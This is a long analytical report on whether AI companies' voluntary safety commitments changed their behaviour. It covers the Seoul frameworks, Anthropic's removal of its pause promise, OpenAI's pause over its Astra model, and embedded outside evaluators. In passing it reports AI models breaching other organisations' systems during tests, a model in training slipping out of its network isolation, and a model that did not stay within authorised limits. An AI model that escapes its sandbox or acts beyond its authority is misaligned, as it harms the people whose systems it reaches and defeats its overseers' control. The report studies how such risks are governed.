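Most of the 2023 White House promises didn't require companies to publish anything, so Wang and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a company had broken a promise or just kept quiet. The pledge AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is easier to check because it required each company to publish a safety framework by a set date. Twelve of the 20 signatories had done so by a few weeks after the deadline. But three of those 12 had a framework by the month of the summit, and half of the 12 frameworks lack at least one of the main parts the pledge asked for.

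### What the companies signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Sixteen companies signed, including firms from the United States, China and the Middle East. The UK government added more names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

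Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, summarises what the framework should contain. The company sets thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and words them so that people can tell when a model has crossed one. It explains how it will keep the risk below them, for example by changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights against theft. If it can't, it promises not to develop or release the model. The UK government featured this last promise prominently in its announcement.

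For example, a company might set its threshold as the ability to guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. It tests each new model for this ability. If a model has it, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and blocking dangerous answers, and then checks whether they work. If they don't, the company doesn't release the model and stops developing it.

The companies were to publish their frameworks at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI.

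### Who published, and when

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and keeps a running list of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines the list from the end of 2025 with METR's March 2025 count (METR, 2025) and with dates from Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which stores a later copy of the list.

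| First framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before Seoul or in the same month | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| After Seoul, by March 2025 | Meta (3 February 2025), Microsoft (8 February 2025), Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (as a draft) |
| April to December 2025 | None |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

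IBM summarised the AI governance practices it already had, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. Another six of the 20 signatories have published nothing.

In June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". If he believes that, it would explain Mistral's failure to publish a framework better than its decision to sign.

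### How many frameworks did the pledge add?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies published frameworks following the Seoul summit, but the summit didn't prompt all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. Google DeepMind released its framework in May 2024, too close to the summit to have written it from scratch in response, though it may have timed the release for the summit. The Seoul pledge could still have influenced later versions. Anthropic published a second version in October 2024, and Google DeepMind did so in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

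The pledge could have prompted at most nine frameworks. Seventeen signatories had none at the end of May 2024, and nine of them (53%) had one ten months later.

Some of the nine frameworks published in the ten months after the summit might have appeared anyway. Three companies had published frameworks in the eight months before the summit ended. At that pace, the next ten months would have brought about four more (3 ÷ 8 × 10 ≈ 3.8), which would mean the pledge added about five. This interrupted time series has only three data points before the summit, so the pledge could easily have added two or eight.

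The signatories did well compared with DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers that neither signed nor published a framework. But three other Chinese developers, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, signed without publishing, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all signed a separate set of safety commitments from a Chinese state research institute, and they may pay more attention to their own government than to a summit abroad.

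Companies may also have published frameworks because they expected new laws. Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The obligations on these companies began in August 2025, so the companies could anticipate them when they wrote their frameworks. But Meta published a framework a week before the Paris summit and later declined to sign the code, so the code is unlikely to have been its main reason. Mistral signed the code and may have given the AI Office a framework that isn't public.

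California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework whether or not they went to Seoul. If the law would have made Meta and xAI publish in 2026 anyway, the pledge led them to publish about a year earlier. The pledge would still have had an effect in that case, and the extra year may have mattered. Stelling and colleagues describe the frameworks as a source for new legislation, so they may have helped shape the laws that now make them compulsory.

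Customers may also have wanted frameworks, since a company that builds a product on someone else's model can inherit its risks. And companies copied each other. METR publishes templates, and SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues work, helped G42 write its framework. But a deadline, unlike customer demand or imitation, explains why Meta and Microsoft published within five days of each other, just before the Paris summit, and why no other signatory published in the rest of 2025.

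The pledge therefore probably caused or hastened most of the nine later frameworks. Even if it caused only five of the 12, that share would exceed the 26% evaluators found for food companies, the best result in England's Responsibility Deal. However, a framework is only an output, so its publication doesn't show that the pledge made AI safer.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks each of the 12 frameworks for nine elements. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and plans for updating the policy. Fewer contain the central parts of the Seoul pledge. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when the company would halt a release, and eight say when it would halt development.

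Only six have all three of these parts. Three belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Meta, Microsoft and G42 are the only companies that signed the pledge and then published a first framework with all three parts. This test is strict, because the pledge also let companies define thresholds by something other than a model's capabilities. Nvidia, for instance, sorts models into risk categories partly by their intended use.

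The pledge was about severe risks, but some companies wrote about different risks from those the governments had in mind. Cohere, which METR credits with only four of the nine elements, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. It leaves out nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, arguing that research on these dangers is still immature. These choices may suit its products.

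Stelling and colleagues rated how firmly and completely the companies had committed themselves, whereas METR checked whether each element was present. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, measuring them, reducing them, and deciding who is in charge. Saying that the company "may consider" a step scores lower than promising to take it. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

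| Company | Elements present, of nine (METR) | Score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The two rankings are similar, but a framework can be complete and still score poorly. Microsoft's framework has every element METR looked for and scores 18%. All 12 frameworks mention accountability, but seven score zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk is also zero.

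The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices and AI companies have had about two years. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best answer any of the 12 had given on each criterion. That is three times the median of 18%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything new.

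The three oldest frameworks average 29%, compared with 16% for the nine later ones. The pledge therefore added more to the number of frameworks than to their quality, although the companies with the three oldest have had more time to revise theirs and probably have more staff to do it.

Companies scored lowest on stating how much risk they are willing to accept, the area where the pledge was most specific. Every company scored below 25%. The pledge asked for thresholds that let people assess whether a model has breached them, but many thresholds depend on words like "severe" that nobody has tied to a measurement. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, had a threshold for models able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Two careful testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the help was significant.

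G42's third place, above Google DeepMind, needs some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and METR also found all nine elements in G42's text, so favouritism probably isn't the only reason for the score. But a company can more easily write a framework that scores well with help from the people who later score it.

### From text to conduct

Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because they assessed only the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers other evidence of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta makes more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind more often writes that it "may" do something. Reading only the promises would mislead an evaluator if Google DeepMind does more than it promises, or Meta less.

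The Future of Life Institute's index covers both the text of companies' safety frameworks and, in a separate area called risk assessment, the tests companies had run on their leading models. Seven academics and campaigners graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, though not every reviewer graded every area. The table also gives the version of each framework that the index lists.

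| Company | Signed the Seoul pledge | Framework listed | Grade for framework | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Version 3.2, April 2026 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Version 2, April 2025 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Version 3.1, April 2026 | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | Version 2, April 2026 | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | August 2025 | D | D− |
| Z.ai | Yes | None | D− | F |
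| Mistral | Yes | None | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F | F |

Of the four companies without a framework, the two that had signed got the same framework grades as the two that had not, with one D− and one F in each pair. Signing without publishing a framework seems to have made no difference to these reviewers. Companies with better frameworks also tend to test more, but this doesn't show that the frameworks caused the testing, because companies that care about safety, or have the money for it, would do more of both.

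The index took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI, so it is not an independent check on Stelling and colleagues. Companies also earn credit on the index for answering the Institute's questionnaire and for endorsing an Institute-backed statement against building superintelligence, but those indicators are outside the two areas in the table.

The grades for testing are based mostly on what companies publish, plus questionnaire answers from five of the nine, and the Institute says it can't verify the companies' claims. The reviewers still found gaps, even among the leaders. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to its own use of a new model, and it said outside testers finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. This makes OpenAI look worse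 than companies that didn't disclose their timing, although those companies may have done the same.

The index also records how far companies have carried out their frameworks. Anthropic told the Institute that it had put most of its policies and safeguards into practice, and the index gives Meta the same status. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still "in progress" more than a year after the Paris deadline, when OpenAI's first framework was two and a half years old. These are largely the companies' own accounts, which have the same weaknesses as the stakeholder ratings of the vaccine and influenza plans. Companies have little reason to admit that they have mostly not carried out a framework, so "in progress" is probably the more reliable answer.

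### A model without its report

A model release can show whether a company follows its framework. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing its test results. This is a clearer failure than most of those in the White House study, because xAI had said what it would publish and outsiders could see that it hadn't.

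xAI's framework was still a draft at the time, which the company could offer as a defence. But the Paris deadline had passed five months earlier, so the lack of a final version was itself a missed promise. Grok 4 also scored above the cyber thresholds that the draft had set. When xAI published the final version in August, it had removed specific thresholds that had been in the draft. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI dropped them because Grok 4 had crossed them or because it had come to think they measured the wrong thing. The final version does set numerical limits for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control. However, the Institute's reviewers found that it doesn't say what happens to a release if a model exceeds them.

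Scores based on a framework's text don't capture a failure like this. Stelling and colleagues take each framework at face value, so a promise to share test results earns the same credit whether or not the company keeps it. They acknowledge this, and add that without independent auditing, outsiders can't tell a company with good practices and a thin document from one with a detailed document and poor follow-through.

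### The frameworks in 2026

Companies have revised their frameworks at very different rates. Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Microsoft's original February 2025 text was still current in March 2026. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning from its tests, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which promise applied on a given day. Several revisions loosened promises to pause.

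Some new promises are at least easy to check. In its April 2026 framework, Meta promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down. By June it had not published one for its model Muse Spark. Anthropic says it will publish a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less, because it is much harder to fine a company for breaking a promise to act "as appropriate" than for crossing a precise threshold it committed to.

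## What happened when AI safety commitments became costly to keep?

Publishing a safety framework requires little of an AI company, but following one can mean holding back a finished model while competitors sell theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced that kind of commercial disadvantage in 2026, and what they did is better evidence of whether their promises constrain them than anything in the frameworks.

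### What a costly decision can show

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be serious about its pledge or to be an opportunist that keeps it only when convenient. If keeping the pledge costs nothing, both kinds will keep it, and she learns nothing about which kind the company is. But suppose keeping it requires delaying a profitable model, and a serious company would do so 80% of the time and an opportunist 10% of the time. If the company delays, she should raise her estimate that it is serious from 50% to 89% (0.8 ÷ 0.9).

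This inference works only if the company would rather have broken its promise. After a security breach, an opportunist may also delay to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity. If an opportunist would delay 60% of the time, the same delay raises the probability only to 57% (0.8 ÷ 1.4). An evaluator should therefore check what else was pushing the company to delay, such as an accident, a government, its customers or its rivals.

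Even 89% would not show that the wording of the pledge matters. A serious company might delay because its staff or chief executive are worried, even if it had no written policy.

### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. In the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* compares the old and new terms, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the reporting duties in the last row.

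| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is about to reach the next level and the safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses development and release | No general promise to pause |
| The most demanding measures, such as a high standard of protection against theft of model weights | Anthropic's own commitments | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in place | In force | Not lowered |
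| Reporting | Tied to the capability levels | A public safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with external review |

Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a rival, and the policy has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. The change is therefore narrower than a decision never to pause, which is how some readers understood it. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has such a lead, because the company itself judges how far ahead it is.

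Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. If it stopped alone, less careful companies could overtake it, which it thinks would be worse for safety. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Food companies gave a similar reason for promising so little in England's Responsibility Deal.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It had also always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments. On one reading, the company used a right it had openly kept. But some outsiders remember its staff describing the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that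 some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless.

Anthropic had earlier changed a 2023 promise to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time a model reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025 with third-level protections but without the promised detailed warning signs for the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would count as the fourth level.

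In both cases the company changed the text, so an evaluator who compares its conduct with the version in force would find no violation. To see what Anthropic had given up, she would have to compare its conduct with the original version. Outsiders also can't tell how close the company was to having to pause in February 2026. But the revision shows that Anthropic thought it might one day find the promise too burdensome to keep.

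### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI kept its main rule on dangerous models and had to apply it six months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

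For hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and was monitoring all the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing down a model specifically because of its hacking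 ability.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests with experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and that its safeguards were now good enough.

The release of GPT-6 Astra began two days later with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities, and wider access for people who defend computer systems was to follow. OpenAI warned other customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.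 In November, OpenAI launched a cybersecurity product called GPT-6 Cyber, so it was probably releasing these abilities in stages rather than withholding them permanently.

OpenAI's conduct closely matched the framework, which required safeguards during development. The company paused development work that lacked them. Astra had not attacked anyone, so OpenAI was acting on test results alone. It could also have rated Astra only High, since nobody outside the company could overrule it.

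But the rule was vague about when OpenAI could resume. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient. A critic had argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document was a weak commitment because it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and nothing else stood in the way, someone who tried five times would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁵). OpenAI has other layers of protection, so the real risk is lower. Outsiders have no figure to compare with the 91.5%, so they can't tell whether OpenAI would also have released Astra on 3 September if it had refused only 80%.

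Other pressures could explain the delay too. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July. In June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring. The announcement was also good publicity, because calling a model dangerously capable advertises its abilities to customers. It is also unclear how much OpenAI lost by waiting. It had not given a release date, and part of the 27 days between the first announcement and the release would have gone to ordinary testing.

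### Pauses after the breaches

The July breach happened during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let tasks resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

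The framework didn't clearly require these steps. OpenAI had rated Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, as High. At that level it promised safeguards before release but not during development, so the Critical rule did not cover Sol. However, some of the training OpenAI paused was for Astra, which did come under the rule once the company thought it might be Critical.

OpenAI's explanations vary. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, cites both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, describes the two-week pause as a response to the breach. Neither gives the dates of the pause, so outsiders can't tell whether it began before OpenAI had doubts about Astra's rating.

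OpenAI reported that the measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a sum. Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen cheaper measures, although after such a public breach, continuing without better security might have cost even more.

The company also concluded that its framework was out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

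In another failure on 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to get round its isolation and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a document OpenAI published in November. Including the two weeks in summer, the company stopped at least some of its most important training for 25 days.

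On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's November document *Managing frontier AI risk* discusses holding the model back and describes a requirement for "safety cases", which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to train or use. The company accepts that this will slow its releases.

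This decision is probably the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a planned product before it had harmed any customer. The decision also followed a standard OpenAI had published on 1 September, which said that models with Astra's hacking ability need "a very high standard for alignment", including staying within authorised limits. A new model then fell short of that standard, and OpenAI didn't release it.

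The timing makes the motive less clear. The news came eight days after the September failure and a day before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Trump to discuss AI safety. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies. OpenAI could also still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it was giving up an improvement, not its main product.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside testing of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It did this six months after it had stopped promising to pause. OpenAI, which still had a rule about safeguards during development, responded to a similar incident in much the same way.

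### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

In September, the two companies made a new promise that would burden them in a different way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 12 September that AI companies should slow down, and committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed their "editorial independence".

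Evaluators with inside access should find problems that the usual outside testing misses. Outside evaluators had often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

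Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to regret the promise almost immediately, since evaluators who see everything can also leak trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed sources saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. The article was published later, so it can't have caused the change, although the reporters' questions might have. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

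Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after it. The table compares the promises with the terms. Its sources are Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) for OpenAI.

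| | September promise | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, chosen separately for each assessment |
| Publication | Independent of the company | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

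Anthropic came close to keeping its promise, at least with one evaluator, METR. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Some of this work had already begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year, and Anthropic's February policy already provided for external review. The pledge added much deeper access, which METR probably would not have had by October otherwise.

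OpenAI delivered less than Altman promised. Its four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which makes it harder for the company to hide a finding.

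OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The current terms may be a first stage, then. But staff who want to speak to assessors have some reason to be nervous. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

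Competition and public alarm explain the original promise better than government pressure does. The White House Accord, at least, can't have prompted it, because the accord came 17 days later. Researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and Altman matched Amodei's offer quickly. The accord may now help the promises last. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force, and companies that can show working audits may hope to avoid that or to shape the rules.

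The accord could also lower expectations. It calls for an external auditor to check a company's controls but has no provision for employee-like access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He finds OpenAI's claim plausible but thinks the pledge remains unmet. Signing the weaker collective promise gave OpenAI a commitment it could truthfully say it had kept.

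It is too early to judge the accord itself, because its first deadlines, including those for the internal team and the external auditor, fall on 31 December. Reuters reports that the companies must also announce by then how they will put their controls into practice. Anthropic and OpenAI are working with outside evaluators, but the companies and the White House must decide whether these count as the auditor. Baker Botts notes that commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are.

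### Written thresholds or events?

Astra is the main evidence that written thresholds mattered. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before the model existed and had written down how it would respond. When its tests suggested that Astra might have reached that level, the company announced the pause the next day. Without a threshold, its leaders would have had to agree in August on what counted as too dangerous, with a valuable model at stake. OpenAI had followed the same pattern in June 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face breach, when it set out extra safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology.

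Anthropic's revision also suggests that written promises constrain companies somewhat. A company that expected to ignore its promise to pause would have had little reason to delete it and face weeks of criticism. But the constraint seems limited, since Anthropic could remove the promise in a single revision.

The pauses suggest that events, more than written rules, led the companies to pause. OpenAI stopped much more than its framework required after the July breach and again after the September failure. Anthropic paused in August without a general promise to do so. If written rules were the main cause, OpenAI, which had kept one, should have behaved differently from Anthropic, which had weakened its own. However, this compares only two companies, which had different incidents and different remaining rules.

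The events also weaken the Astra case. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before the company announced that Astra might be Critical. People who had just seen what the older models could do may have read Astra's results more cautiously, and journalists and regulators would have been harsh about a second attack by a model that OpenAI had rated only High. Nobody can say how OpenAI would have rated Astra if the attack had not happened.

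Events probably explain why OpenAI stopped training, and the framework probably explains part of how it handled Astra, such as its attention to security during development as well as at release. Either could explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had published the relevant standard four weeks earlier but had written it in response to the breach.

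## What evidence would show that a commitment changed an AI company's behaviour?

Outsiders can't tell whether written promises or accidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work in 2026, and two companies are too few to settle the question. A better test would compare what many companies did before and after making a commitment with what similar companies did without making one. Nobody has put together the records this would need for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain and notes that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them, partly because companies publish little and there are no standard external audits.

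Researchers have collected opinions instead.

### What experts and participants say

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 92 were invited and 51 replied. It asked what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The experts rated 50 statements from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The average rating was 1.39, and a majority agreed with all but one of the statements. Almost all (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, and let outsiders audit their models. Notifying other companies had the lowest average rating, 0.4.

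These answers are about what companies should do, and a company may not act on its staff's views. Staff of AI companies agreed more (1.54 on average) than people from civil society (1.36) or universities (1.16). Yet when Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence that 16 companies had kept their White House promises, the average score was 53%. The two groups of companies only partly overlap, and some companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. Schuett and colleagues also took some of their statements from what AI companies were already doing or planning, so the staff were partly approving their own practices.

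The survey can still help an evaluator choose what to measure. If nearly all experts want outside audits, she has good reason to count the audits.

Participants in voluntary reporting schemes have given researchers accounts that come closer to showing an effect. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting scheme for the code since February 2025. Participants answer 39 questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without assessing them.

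Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, mostly the people who had written the reports. Many said that preparing a report had improved coordination between departments. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes similar benefits, such as clearer roles and better communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

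These claims are more useful than a rating of "moderate" because someone could check whether a company had given a person a responsibility that nobody held before. But a company could coordinate better without changing any model or release. The example questions Ema and colleagues list cover benefits, incentives, audiences and how outsiders could verify the reports, but none is about a decision the company made differently. The interviewees were also judging their own work, so their answers raise the same doubts as the ratings of the vaccine and influenza plans.

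For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read all 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Most reports did not clearly separate existing practices from planned or trial ones, and few gave figures. About half of the 110 respondents to a survey knew of the scheme but not in any detail. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies explain how their practices have changed over time, and whether the scheme or something else caused the changes.

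Company reports are weak evidence that a commitment changed behaviour if they don't show when the company took each step. OECD (2025) stated that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, based on the developers' own reports. The steps may be real, but a company that took them all in 2022, before the commitment existed, would have submitted the same report.

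Participants strongly object to anyone ranking the reports because they think rankings could penalise honesty and put companies off taking part. They have a point, since a company that admits a weakness would probably lose marks for it. But without comparing companies, an evaluator can't estimate what the scheme changed.

### Signatories and non-signatories

The standard comparison is difference-in-differences. In an invented example, some AI companies sign a pledge to publish a safety report with every new model. The table shows the share of models released with a report in the year before the pledge and the year after.

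| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Other companies | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 20 points | +10 points |

Signatories improved by 30 points, and companies that did not sign improved by 20. If signatories would also have improved by 20 without the pledge, they would have reached 60%, so the pledge added 10 points. This calculation accounts for signatories' higher starting point and for anything that raised both groups equally, such as pressure from customers.

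There are probably too few AI companies for this comparison to work well. If each of the four percentages came from 20 models, chance alone could move the estimate by about 42 points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 350 models in each group in each year, or 1,400 in total. Even that assumes companies decide separately about each model, but one policy usually covers many models.

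The calculation also assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the pledge, which is doubtful if safer companies sign first. Suppose that in the year before the table starts, signatories had gone from 20% to 40% and the others from 20% to 30%. The gap would already have grown by 10 points before anyone signed, and the pledge may have added nothing. An evaluator can check for this with several years of earlier data.

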